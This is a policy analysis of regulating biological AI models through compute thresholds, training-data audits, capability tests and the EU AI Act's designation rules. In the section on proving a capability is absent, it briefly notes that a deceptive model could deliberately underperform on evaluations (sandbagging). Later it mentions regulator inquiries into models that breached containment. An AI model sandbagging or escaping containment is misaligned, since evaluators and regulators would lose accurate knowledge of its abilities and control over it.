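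#### Documents and audits

Developers of biological models often publish the names of their datasets. Epoch AI could identify training data for most of the models in its 2026 count but found compute figures for only a small subset. In this field, outsiders can currently learn what data a model was trained on more easily than how much compute it took, which is the opposite of what Heim and Koessler's ranking of metrics would suggest. Developers of large language models disclose much less about their training data. Rivera notes that the leading ones describe it only at a high level, even for open-weight models such as Llama, so outsiders cannot review it for harmful content.

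Gupta and colleagues recommend standard records of each dataset's path from its source into a model, and a ranking of risky information that regulators could apply to those records. These records would make audits easier, since most developers combine data from many places.

An auditor with access to the real dataset could estimate a large share from a small sample. If 63% of the tokens were biological, a random sample of 10,000 would usually give an answer within one percentage point. Rare data requires a larger sample. If hazardous data makes up a share s of the tokens and the auditor draws n at random, the chance of finding at least one hazardous token is

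1 − (1 − s)^n

which reaches 95% when n is about 3/s. Suppose a developer added UniProtKB's viral proteins to a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, where they would make up 0.01%. The auditor would need about 30,000 draws, which software could handle easily. If the developer had instead added 100,000 tokens of restricted measurements, the auditor would need about 300 million.

For data that rare, searching the whole dataset for known restricted records would be better. A search can find exact copies and close variants but would probably miss the same results rewritten as English prose. Neither method helps if the developer gives the auditor the wrong dataset.

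#### Tests on the trained model

A model usually assigns a higher probability to text from its training data than to similar text it has not seen. An inspector could compare the model's error on restricted records with its error on comparable records created after training. If the error is much lower on the restricted records, the model was probably trained on them.

The comparison is difficult in biology because many sequences are closely related. A model may have a low error on a particular viral protein only because it was trained on a similar one.

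Tests can more easily show whether a developer left out a whole category of data. Evo 2 and AISI's filtered models did poorly on the viruses missing from their training data. If a developer claims to have excluded human viruses but the model predicts their sequences well, a regulator has good reason to question the claim. The test can't measure the share of viral data, though, because a large model may learn a subject from a very small share.

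Planted data could provide clearer evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest adding decoys, meaning realistic but fake records, to restricted datasets so that the data's owners notice when an intruder opens one. If a model could complete a decoy that existed nowhere else, this would also suggest that its developer had used the dataset. But models often can't reproduce a detail reliably unless it appears several times in their training data, so a model might fail to complete a decoy that appeared only once. Repeating the decoy might not help, because developers tend to remove duplicates before training.

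#### Cryptographic records

A developer could also create evidence during training that would be hard to falsify later. It would give the regulator cryptographic hashes of each part of the dataset and of copies of the model saved at regular intervals. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if anyone alters any part of the file. Later, an inspector would choose one interval, collect the data used in it and the model saved at its start, check both against the hashes, and repeat that part of the training. If the result matched the next saved copy, apart from small rounding differences, the developer almost certainly used the declared data in that interval.

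Repeating 1% of a run of 10^25 FLOP would take 10^23 FLOP, or roughly $70,000 of computing at 2024 prices. A regulator could afford that, but such a check can miss a small amount of restricted data. If a developer divided the run into 1,000 intervals and hid restricted data in one of them, an inspector who repeated ten at random would have a 1% chance of choosing it. The inspector could improve the odds by concentrating on the end of training, when developers usually add specialised data and models retain it best.

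The fingerprints show which files the developer used, but somebody still has to examine the files to decide whether they are hazardous. The inspector also needs access to the data and the model's parameters, two of a company's most valuable secrets. A trusted research environment would avoid some of these difficulties for the most sensitive new data, because the operator could record every training run that used it.

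### What the EU and California make developers publish

The EU and California already require developers to publish information about training data, but this information would not show what share of a model's data was biological.

#### The EU's public summary

Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form. The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights, and the Commission tried to balance this against protecting trade secrets.

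For text, providers can choose one of three size bands: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The middle band covers a 10,000-fold range, so a model trained on 2 billion tokens of virology papers would be in the same band as one trained on 9 trillion tokens of ordinary web pages. A provider may give a more exact figure, but it would still be a total for all text. *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, a project that collects the summaries, lists the types of data as text, images, audio and video, with no separate category for biological sequences.

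Providers must also describe their training content in general terms and name their sources. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they list all large public datasets and the top 10% of the internet domains from which they collected data. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. Such a list might show that a developer used a protein database or a virology journal's website, but not how many tokens came from it. A provider might even leave out a protein database, judging it too small a part of the training data to list. At 200 letters per protein, all of UniProtKB comes to about 50 billion tokens, or 0.5% of a 10-trillion-token dataset.

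If a company changes someone else's model enough to become its legal provider, the new summary covers only the data the company added. This would suit a data-type rule, because a small but important addition would not be lost among trillions of older tokens. But a brief fine-tuning run may not make the company a provider, and the summary requirement does not apply to specialised models such as Evo 2, because they are not general-purpose.

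Few providers complied at first. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. The Commission could not impose penalties until August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, explains that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish their summaries.

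The Commission's AI Office can also learn more than the public, because providers have to keep confidential technical documentation that includes the type, origin and main characteristics of their data. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The documentation could easily include the share of biological data, but nothing in the Act specifically requires it.

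#### California's AB 2013

California's law on training data, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released since the beginning of 2022 and available to people in the state. Section 3111 of the Civil Code requires developers to post on their websites a "high-level summary" of the datasets they used. According to the National Law Review, the summary must include the datasets' sources or owners, the general number of data points and a description of their types, among other things.

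California's AB 2013 has no compute threshold and covers developers who substantially modify an existing system, so it could apply to small fine-tuned models, and perhaps to models that generate proteins, if the public in California can use them. But a developer could comply by writing that its system was trained on "scientific papers and public databases" and giving a rough number of records. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* points out that the law does not define "high-level" and provides no compliance mechanism.

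#### What a useful disclosure would contain

To apply a data-share test or an aggregate threshold, a regulator would need to know how many tokens from each field the model processed in training. Microsoft's researchers published such a breakdown for NatureLM's scientific training, so developers can produce one when they have assembled the data themselves. This would be much harder for a general-purpose model trained on web pages, because the developer would first have to sort trillions of tokens by subject.

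*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that developers report all the biology-related data they use in training, including papers and experimental protocols. For a large language model, the list could run to millions of documents. Disclosing only the categories of biological datasets, as the Belfer Center proposes, would take much less work. The categories would be enough for a data-type rule if they matched the BDL levels, but they would not show what share of the training data is biological.

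## Tests of what a model can do

The protein-design model RFdiffusion took little compute to train and learned from ordinary protein structures, so a regulator would find any reason for concern only in what it can do. Under a capability test, a legal duty applies to a model once it performs well enough on a specified evaluation, regardless of the compute or data used to train it.

A legislator writing a rule based on capability tests has to name a capability, choose an evaluation that measures it, decide what result is too high, and attach a duty to it. The threshold can be a score or a description, such as those Anthropic uses to classify its own models. According to the Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), a model reaches the company's "CB-1" level if it could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic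 damage. The higher "CB-2" level concerns novel weapons.

The argument for capability tests is that a model is dangerous because of what people can do with it, and that its data and compute matter only because they affect this. For example, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered language models got clearly different scores on hazard-related questions, but neither a compute threshold nor a practical data-share test could have distinguished them. A capability test also works if the developer dilutes the sensitive data, rewrites it as English prose or distils it from another model. It also lets the developer keep its data mixture secret.

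Heim and Koessler's objections to capability tests are practical. Their provisional ranking from 2024 includes these judgements:

| Feature | Training compute | Amount and quality of data | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with risk | medium | medium | medium to high |
| Ease of measurement | high | medium | medium |
| Difficulty of evasion | high | medium to high | low to medium |
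| Measurable before training | yes | yes | no |
| Verifiable by outsiders | high | medium to high | medium |

### Proposals for capability thresholds

In 2024, when the Commerce Department was planning its reporting rule, a think tank called the Center for Data Innovation made an early proposal that companies report on models above a performance threshold, which would change as AI improved. Its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* argued that some high-compute models could pose minimal threats, while better-performing models with less compute could be far riskier. The think tank also pointed out that the US AI Safety Institute, part of the same department, had just drafted guidelines for judging the risk of misuse by capabilities.

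The comments did not name a test or score. "Performance" seems to have meant general ability, since the stated aim was to identify the most advanced models. A threshold on general ability would account for algorithmic progress but would still miss a small model that is good only at virology.

The Engineering Biology Research Consortium's proposal is more specific to biology. In it, Rivera calls compute a poor proxy for risk, citing results from ProteinGym, a set of public benchmarks for models that predict how mutations affect proteins. Of the 72 models with reported scores on one group of these benchmarks, GEMME, a lightweight model with a few easily understood parameters, ranked tenth, ahead of some much larger protein language models.

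Rivera wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, to bring together biologists, companies and security experts. They would identify capabilities of concern, set a threshold for each and develop quantitative evaluations. Rivera takes two candidate capabilities from the National Academies: inferring how harmful or transmissible a pathogen is from its genetic sequence, and generating novel viruses that can replicate.

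The thresholds would then apply through two channels. The Commerce Department could require private developers to report on models that may have capabilities of concern and submit them to CAISI for testing before release. For federally funded research, the White House science office could require reviews before the grant and before release. The second channel matters because universities build most biological models.

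This is a plan for producing thresholds, and much of the work remains to be done. Rivera notes that experts have little shared understanding of how someone might misuse biological design tools. Many developers of these tools argue that a design on a computer is harmless until somebody makes the molecule, and that most designs fail in the laboratory. Rivera replies that the tools are improving quickly and that identifying a threat at the design stage is better than waiting for physical harm.

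In *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, published by the research organisation RAND in December 2026, Berke, Haydon and colleagues argue that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances in these tools, and that current rules cannot respond to new hazards in near real time. They propose an "if-then" framework that links specific hazardous capabilities to risk thresholds and then to policy responses, including steps policymakers can take to prepare before the capabilities arrive.

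A hypothetical test might measure how well a tool predicts how mutations change the function of viral proteins, by comparing its predictions with unpublished laboratory results. The developer would have to notify the government if the tool scored above a moderate threshold, and restrict access if it scored above a high one. Officials would decide these requirements before a particular company or laboratory had a finished product to defend.

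The idea has support beyond RAND's authors. In 2025 the National Academies recommended that the government develop an if-then strategy that also covered data, under which agencies would watch for the capability a certain dataset could produce if someone collected it. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* reports that participants in an expert workshop strongly favoured such frameworks. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that governments need clear triggers for action before a crisis.

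How well an if-then rule works depends on its list of capabilities. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) addresses what the list should include. Choosing the capabilities is difficult because useful and harmful abilities overlap. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* gives the example of a model that designs antibodies against influenza, which someone could also misuse to make a virus more dangerous. A regulator who set a threshold for that skill would cover much ordinary drug research.

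### How evaluators test language models

Evaluators can test a language model's knowledge with written questions, measure how much it helps people, or have experts judge work that people did with it. The main results collected by the Belfer Center are:

| Evaluation | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| RAND exercise (2024): teams planned hypothetical attacks with and without a model | no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were | models from 2023 |
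| Lawrence Livermore laboratory study (2025) | "consistent with skills-based uplift" | ten participants |
| Controlled study of novices (2026) | people with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet | computer tasks only |
| SecureBio's virology test (April 2026) | an early version of GPT-5.5 beat every human expert who had taken it | knowledge, not laboratory skill |
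| Anthropic's planning exercise (June 2026) | generalists with a model matched or beat specialist teams | a beneficial project, on paper |

#### Question sets

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, tests practical knowledge of virology with its Virology Capabilities Test. Once a model outperforms every expert, a test like this can still show that a model has reached expert level, but it becomes much less useful for deciding which leading model deserves the most attention. By October 2026, Scharfman and Strahle (2026) had cited SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6 Astra in *Biosecurity Strategy* as evidence that models outperform experts at troubleshooting laboratory work.

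A legal threshold set at expert-level performance would therefore cover the leading general-purpose models, but a compute threshold already covers most of them. The performance threshold would add more coverage among smaller models, such as those an expert team has distilled or fine-tuned.

Question sets also go out of date quickly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, estimated in January 2026 that the length of tasks agents can complete on their own was doubling about every 4.3 months. At that rate, it grows nearly sevenfold in a year. If a statute specified a particular test, every new model could be passing it before the regulator had hired the staff to enforce the law.

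A high score may also reflect skill at taking tests. On the original WMDP-Bio, a model could often get the right answer by picking the longest one.

#### Uplift studies

Uplift is how much more people can accomplish with a model than without it. Researchers measure it by giving the same task to two groups, one with a language model and one with only ordinary resources, such as the internet. Uplift is a closer measure of risk than a quiz score, because a model that repeats what anyone can find online adds little danger.

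The 2026 study of novices found a large effect, but the ratio of 4.16 does not show how competent they became. If the internet group answered 5% of questions correctly, the other group would have answered 21% correctly. If the internet group answered 20% correctly, the other group would have answered 83% correctly, which should worry a regulator far more. A law based on uplift would need to specify both how much people improve and the absolute level they reach.

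Small studies can instead miss a real effect. Suppose all five people with access to a model succeed at a task, but only two of the five without it do. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would still arise by chance about one time in six. That evidence is too weak to base a legal duty on, but a laboratory study with hundreds of people would be slow and expensive.

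The controlled study used questions and coding tasks in virology and molecular biology, and did not test laboratory work. The Belfer Center concludes that models substantially lower the barriers to information, but that hands-on skill remains a significant obstacle. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes a longer series of steps, in which someone who intends harm has to form an idea, turn it into biological data such as a genome, turn the data into something living, and then grow and test it. Most evaluations of language models cover only some of these steps. The paper recommends assessments with clear controls and realistic conditions, and warns against mandating tests that lack scientific rigour.

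#### Expert judgement

Anthropic's exercise in June 2026 used a beneficial project as a stand-in. Two-person teams of generalist biologists worked with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and expert graders judged their plans comparable to or better than those of specialist teams. On one task, the generalists did about 16 hours of work with the model. The graders thought the same work could have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

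The comparison of quality is better evidence than the time saved, because the graders only estimated how long the task would take without AI, and nobody did it that way. The task also produced only plans. The evaluators saw the models invent references, lose track of requirements during long sessions and recover poorly from errors.

Anthropic placed both models at CB-1 but below CB-2. It described the second decision as "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". Two months earlier, it had more clearly judged Claude Mythos Preview to be below CB-2. It also concluded that the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel weapons.

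A company applying its own policy can settle such a case by judgement. If a legal duty depended on the answer, the company would have a financial reason to answer no, and a regulator who disagreed would have to defend its view in court. A numerical score would be easier to enforce but would probably be a less direct measure of the danger.

### How evaluators test biological models

Most biological models cannot answer exam questions, so researchers usually compare their predictions with laboratory measurements. One common measure is Spearman's rank correlation. Suppose a laboratory measures how well n variants of a protein work and ranks them from best to worst. A model ranks the same variants from their sequences. If d is the difference between a variant's two ranks, and there are no ties,

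ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, and random guessing averages 0. If a model ranks five variants correctly except for swapping two neighbours, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9.

Such a score measures skill well but provides little information about hazard. The proteins in a benchmark may come from harmless organisms, and a model that ranks existing variants well may be unable to design a new one. Even a high score on viral proteins would not show how much the model helps someone who wants to cause harm. Rivera finds these results "difficult to map directly to a risk assessment" and suggests two other kinds of evaluation. One, analogous to uplift studies, would measure whether a tool helps a non-expert design hazardous molecules. The other would test a tool on hazardous molecules or safer stand-ins.

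Tests of biological tools would be hard to standardise because the tools differ in their inputs and outputs. One tool takes a sequence and returns a structure, another takes a structure and returns a sequence, and a third predicts whether a drug will bind to its target. An evaluator may need a new test for each category. Language models, by contrast, all accept the same questions in English, so evaluators can rank them on a single scale.

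RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed AI-enabled biological tools for their Global Risk Index (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). They found 1,131 tools across eight categories, including protein engineering, viral vector design and the prediction of pathogen properties, and selected 57 for closer study. Each of the 57 received a composite score based on its capabilities relevant to misuse, its maturity and its availability.

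RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of the 57 tools as "Red", the level of highest concern. Another 15 are "Amber", meaning they need individual follow-up, and the remaining 29 need no immediate action. Some of the Red tools can predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity.

Unlike a pure capability test, the index also takes access into account. That seems sensible, because a mature tool that anyone can download is a greater concern than an equally powerful prototype that only its makers can run. But the index sorts tools for deeper testing and doesn't measure what anyone has achieved with them, so a Red rating is better evidence that a tool needs further testing than of how much harm it could do.

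### Results that come too late

A developer can estimate compute before training begins, but an evaluator needs a trained model to test. By then the developer has spent the money on training, and someone could steal the model. Heim and Koessler think forecasts of capabilities made before training are too unreliable to substitute for tests.

Rivera proposes testing models between training and release, reasoning that this is early enough to prevent most misuse because the public cannot misuse a model before its release. This works best if the developer will accept a delay, which academic custom discourages. When Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 without its full code, scientists protested in an open letter, and the company released the code and parameters within six months. At least eight of the 13 tools that Zakaria's team rated most concerning were already open source, so a test can no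 longer keep them from the public.

Evaluators can also test intermediate versions of a model during training. This suits a large language model that trains for months, but not a small biological model that a laboratory trains in a few days.

For such models, a review before training may be the only early option. Rivera's review before a federal grant would work this way, and *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* is about "upstream" reviews of risks and benefits. But at that stage a reviewer has only a plan, and has to predict the model's capabilities from the intended task, the data and the compute. The paper also selects the models it covers by their training data, which must include "substantial quantities" of biological data other than ordinary language.

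### Proving that a capability is absent

If a model completes a dangerous task, it clearly has the capability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. After n independent failures, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 3/n. The same arithmetic applies to an auditor who samples a dataset at random. After 100 failures, the true rate could still be 3%, and someone who made 50 attempts at that rate would have a 78% chance of at least one success. They would also have to recognise the success, which is often easy for computer code or a factual answer but may take long laboratory work for a biological design.

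A test covers only the prompts the evaluator tried. Heim and Koessler note that slight changes in wording can produce very different results. Anthropic says better prompting and supporting software could probably reduce several weaknesses evaluators saw in its June models. A result therefore shows the least a model can do, and users may find ways to get more from it after release.

Some developers may also want a low score. Heim and Koessler warn that companies could choose favourable tests or design models to score badly while keeping the ability being tested. A deceptive model could also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. A compute threshold is much harder to cheat in these ways.

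Regulators can reduce these problems by keeping the questions secret, running the tests themselves and demanding a version of the model without its safeguards. They can also fine-tune the model before testing it. This seems essential for an open-weight biological model, because fine-tuning may undo the effect of data filtering. In 2024 Heim and Koessler doubted that regulators had the expertise to do this. The UK AI Security Institute has since shown that it has this expertise, but few governments have anything comparable.

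Another precaution is to set the legal threshold below the dangerous level of ability, so that the rule still covers a model with somewhat more ability than the test detected. A lower threshold also covers more harmless models. This margin makes sense for a duty such as further testing, but is harder to justify for a ban on release.

### Tools that change the result

A language model's score also depends on what software it can use. RAND tested whether seven leading AI agents built on language models could choose a suitable biological tool for a task. It then examined how the agents used ESM3, a protein model, and EVEscape, which predicts mutations that could help viruses escape antibodies. RAND treated the ability to run such tools without help as a possible route to many kinds of risk.

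*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) focuses on tools that materially help with biological design, optimisation or experiment planning, especially when agents use them. It was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading AI companies. Zakaria warns that connecting a biological tool to a general-purpose model could lower the barriers to misuse. The tool may be too difficult for a novice, and the language model may be poor at reading sequences, so testing each separately could give reassuring results. Together, they might let a novice use the expert tool by giving instructions in English.

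Testing every combination of agents and tools is impractical. Seven agents and the index's 57 tools make 399 pairs, not counting changes to prompts or the addition of a third program. A regulator could instead test each agent with a standard set of tools and repeat the tests when an important new tool appears. This would miss unusual combinations but give a far more realistic result than testing the agent alone.

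An agent's developer cannot control which tools other people publish later. If a rule made the developer responsible for any capability those tools add, a model could cross a capability threshold without any change to its parameters. A compute threshold or a rule on training data would avoid this problem, but neither would cover the new danger.

### Laboratories that cannot run the tests

Large AI companies have teams of evaluators, and the EU already requires providers of the biggest models to evaluate those models. By contrast, a few university researchers may have built a biological model for a single paper. In Epoch AI's count of 1,196 models, only 2.3% had reported tests for dangerous abilities before release, and 68% of those were leading language models. The rest were about nine other models, including Evo 2.

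Academics may have reasons other than carelessness for testing few of their models. Many of the models may be plainly harmless, and few suitable evaluations exist. A university group would also struggle to commission an uplift study, and an evaluation that used real hazards could require security the group does not have. For open-source projects, the Center for Data Innovation points out that it is often unclear who owns or possesses the model, which would also make it unclear who had to arrange the test.

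The government could do the testing instead. Rivera proposes that CAISI evaluate private models and that researchers get dedicated funding to develop evaluations of biological tools. The Department of Energy's national laboratories have the computers and the experience handling secrets to host risky models. Government testing would shift the cost from the model's developer to the taxpayer, which seems fair because the tests serve public security, but the regulator's capacity would limit how many models could be tested.

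Cheaper self-assessments could handle the easy cases. *Ten quick tips for mitigating dual-use risks* (Hattab, 2026) adapts a review process that institutions already use for sensitive research. Researchers identify possible dangers, weigh them against the benefits, and repeat the review as the project changes. RAND plans a calculator that would estimate a model's risk from the characteristics and release plans developers enter, but stresses that it will not serve as a safety certificate. These methods rely on the developer's honesty and describe expected abilities instead of measuring them, so they can show which models need a proper test but cannot replace one.

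### Choosing which models to test

Nobody can test every model thoroughly, so a capability threshold needs a rule that is easier to apply for choosing which models to test this way. Heim and Koessler would use compute to choose them, and therefore think it is misguided to debate whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds.

Using training compute to decide which models to test suits large general-purpose models but works badly for biological tools. RFdiffusion used about 1/470 of the old biological threshold of 10^23 operations, so a regulator that tested only models above that threshold would never have tested it.

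The regulator could instead select models by training data or by task. The table compares these filters on four cases, using the data levels that Bloomfield and colleagues proposed and RAND's eight tool categories.

| Model | Compute above 10^23 | Data at BDL-1 or above | Task in RAND's categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading language model | test | unclear, depends on whether papers count | unclear, depends on its use |
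| RFdiffusion | do not test | probably do not test | test |
| Small model that predicts traits of human viruses | do not test | test | test |
| Large model trained only on plant proteins | test | do not test | test if people use it for design |

Selecting by task catches both of the small specialised models. It also takes little effort, because a developer knows what a tool is for and usually says so in the paper that introduces it. However, it catches too many models. Protein engineering and small-molecule design together make up about half of Epoch AI's models, and most of those have nothing to do with weapons.

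RAND's index shows one way to choose which tools to test. Its researchers narrowed 1,131 tools to 57 and rated 28 of those Red or Amber, few enough that a regulator could realistically arrange detailed tests for them. But more than half of the 57 had appeared in the 18 months before the study, so a list like this soon needs replacing. RAND's planned observatory would search for new tools automatically, use a specialised language model to read their technical descriptions and pass the most worrying ones to experts.

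A search of this kind can find only publicly described tools. It would miss models that drug companies build and keep private, and would find many others only after release. To learn of these models in time, a regulator would need developers to report them under a rule that developers can apply before any evaluation. The rule would have to be based on something developers already know, such as the model's task, its compute or the data they plan to use.

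## Laws that combine compute with other criteria

Adding a criterion to a law narrows it if a model must meet every criterion, and widens it if meeting any one is enough. Executive Order 14110 combined criteria in both ways, covering any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model trained primarily on biological sequences with more than 10^23.

The EU's AI Act combines compute with other criteria more flexibly. A general-purpose model falls in the Act's strictest category if it exceeds the compute threshold or if the European Commission designates it. When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission can consider its data and whether it works with biological sequences. But most biological models may not count as general-purpose, which would exclude them from the category.

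### How the Commission can designate a model

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them unless the provider shows otherwise. A model below that threshold also qualifies if the Commission finds that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The legislators gave their reasons in the EU AI Act's *Recital 111*, part of the law's explanatory preamble. They described compute as "one of the relevant approximations" for capability at the time, and added individual decisions for models that the threshold misses. The EU AI Act lists seven criteria for these decisions in Annex XIII:

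| Criterion | What it could show about biology |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | nothing |
| Quality or size of the dataset, for example in tokens | something, if "quality" includes content |
| Training compute, or estimated cost, time or energy | nothing |
| Types of input and output, "e.g. biological sequences" | whether the model works with sequences |
| Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy and access to tools | skill at biology, if somebody tests it |
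| Impact on the EU market, presumed at 10,000 registered business users | nothing |
| Number of registered end-users | nothing |

None of the seven criteria in the annex covers the share, amount or hazard of biological data used in training. The only measure the annex suggests for data is the number of tokens, regardless of their content. The Commission could read "quality" more broadly, but nothing in the annex indicates that it would.

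The criterion gives biological sequences as an example of a model's inputs and outputs, not of its training data. A language model trained only on virology papers takes in and produces English, so this criterion would not single it out. Read literally, the criterion could also cover almost any chatbot, since a user can type in a protein as a string of letters. GPT-5.2 accepts such strings but did badly on the sequence tasks that Shanghai AI Laboratory used to test Intern-S1-Pro. The criterion is useful only when combined with an evaluation of how well a model handles sequences.

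The Act is also unclear about what a model's capabilities must be equivalent to. Recital 111 defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. On a strict reading, a mixed-data model would have to rival the best chatbots overall. But Annex XIII also refers to state-of-the-art thresholds "for each modality", meaning each type of input and output, which suggests that the Commission could compare a model with the best models at handling biological sequences. The difference would matter for a model like Intern-S1-Pro, which did far better than leading chatbots on those sequence tasks. If its total training compute is below 10^25 FLOP, the Commission would have a reason to consider designating it under the broader reading, but probably not under the strict one.

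The criterion on tools could cover a danger that rules on training data miss. The European Commission says a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in a designation. It could therefore consider a language model's ability to run a protein model, though it would first need evidence of what the two models can do together.

#### Procedure

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientists. The EU AI Act's *Recital 113* explains that this power covers models the Commission did not know about and models whose providers failed to notify it. A provider can later ask for a reassessment, but must wait at least six months and give new, detailed and objective reasons.

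The EU AI Act also lets the Commission update Annex XIII through delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation. The Commission could presumably use one to add the amount or kind of biological data to the annex's criteria without repeating the full legislative process. It would then have firmer grounds for designating a mixed-data model, and developers would know in advance that their data mixture matters.

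It is unclear whether the Commission has designated any model. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which covers the panel's work up to 23 November, mentions enforcement actions but no designations. The Commission appointed the panel only in June 2026, ten months after the duties for general-purpose models took effect. The panel had contributed questions to formal requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models breached containment. It was still deciding the scope of its first work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. An alert about a biological model therefore doesn't seem imminent, although the Commission could act without one.

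### Why a biological model may not be "general-purpose"

The Commission can designate only general-purpose models. The Act defines these as models that display "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into many other systems. It does not define generality. ESM3, for example, can generate protein sequences, predict structures and annotate functions, which are distinct tasks but all concern proteins.

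The preamble is ambiguous about whether biological models count as general-purpose. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, note that Recital 98 treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision, which needs no human labels. On that basis, ESM3, ESM2-15B and Evo 2 would all qualify. The examples in Recital 99, however, are models that handle text, audio, images or video. Recital 110 lists biological risks among the systemic risks and mentions lower barriers to weapons development, so legislators clearly considered biology, but perhaps only as a subject that chatbots might help people with.

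The Commission's 2025 guidelines largely rule out treating biological models as general-purpose. Under the guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. The Commission argues that models trained to generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other modality gives such a wide range of capabilities. Its examples of models that are not general-purpose include ones trained to play chess or to model "weather patterns or physical systems".

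The US executive order used the same 10^23 threshold, but a model above it had to be trained primarily on biological data to be covered, whereas in the EU it normally has to generate language or images. Adding English text to a protein model's training data could therefore take it out of the American rule but bring it into the European one. NatureLM, which answers written instructions about proteins and DNA, would probably count as general-purpose in the EU if the regulator included the compute Meta used to train Llama 3, though Microsoft might not count as its provider because Microsoft's training added only about 1% to that compute. A protein model with the same biological skills but no English would probably not count as general-purpose.

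#### The case of ESM3

Qureshi and colleagues chose ESM3 as a test case because it is prominent and its smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download. The versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters are available only through the developer's service, which applies safety filters to requests. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3.

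Their analysis treats language as the main obstacle, but the open version probably fails the compute criterion too. They give its training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, which appears to be the figure for the largest version. The smallest trained on 771 billion tokens, so the usual formula gives

6 × 1.4 × 10^9 × 7.71 × 10^11 ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

or about a fifteenth of 10^23. If the Commission simply dropped the language requirement, the criterion would cover the largest version, which sits behind a safety filter, and still leave out the one that anybody can modify.

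They also argue that regulating ESM3 would be desirable. They divided a biological attack into seven broad steps and judged that a model like ESM3 could make four of them easier. But they based these judgements on ESM3's documentation, without testing them, and acknowledge that the ratings are subjective. Their analysis is a reasonable argument for looking more closely at ESM3, but it would be weak support for a formal designation, which a provider would probably contest.

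#### Ways around the obstacle

In *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, Hopkins (2025) suggests two ways to cover such models without changing the law. One is for the Commission to clarify that "language" includes the language of proteins or DNA. The guidelines don't require the language to be human, and companies already use the word when marketing these models. Nvidia, for instance, has described Evo 2 as using the "language of life".

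This reading seems strained. The Commission singled out language because people can use it to communicate and reason about almost anything, which is not true of amino-acid sequences. A chess game can also be written as a string of symbols, and the guidelines exclude chess models. Qureshi and colleagues, who share Hopkins's aim, think the guidelines leave little room to interpret "language" as anything other than human language.

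Hopkins's other suggestion is more promising, because the European Commission could decide that performing many tasks within biology is general enough. The guidelines allow for a model that misses the usual criterion but "exceptionally" displays significant generality. The Commission says in its FAQ that the criterion is "not an absolute rule" and that even a model below 10^23 FLOP can qualify. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

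Hopkins argues that even a narrow biological model could qualify if its output can feed into other models, because the combination may do far more than any one of them. This reasoning about risk is sound, but it would be hard to limit as a legal test because developers can combine almost any two pieces of scientific software.

Qureshi and colleagues offer four remedies, which could work together:

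| Remedy | Who would have to act | Likely effect on biological models |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret "general-purpose" broadly and designate ESM3 | Commission | covers one model at a time |
| Revise the guidelines, for example to recognise generality within one field | Commission | covers broad models such as ESM3 and Evo 2 |
| Amend Article 51 so that a model need not be general-purpose | EU legislators | could reach narrow models too |
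| Use other laws, such as export controls or the proposed Biotech Act | mostly EU legislators | depends on the final text |

They consider designation the easiest option in the short term and would prefer to combine it with new guidelines. Export controls are a less obvious fit. The EU's list of controlled items includes some biotechnology but no biological AI models, and adding them would not address misuse inside the EU.

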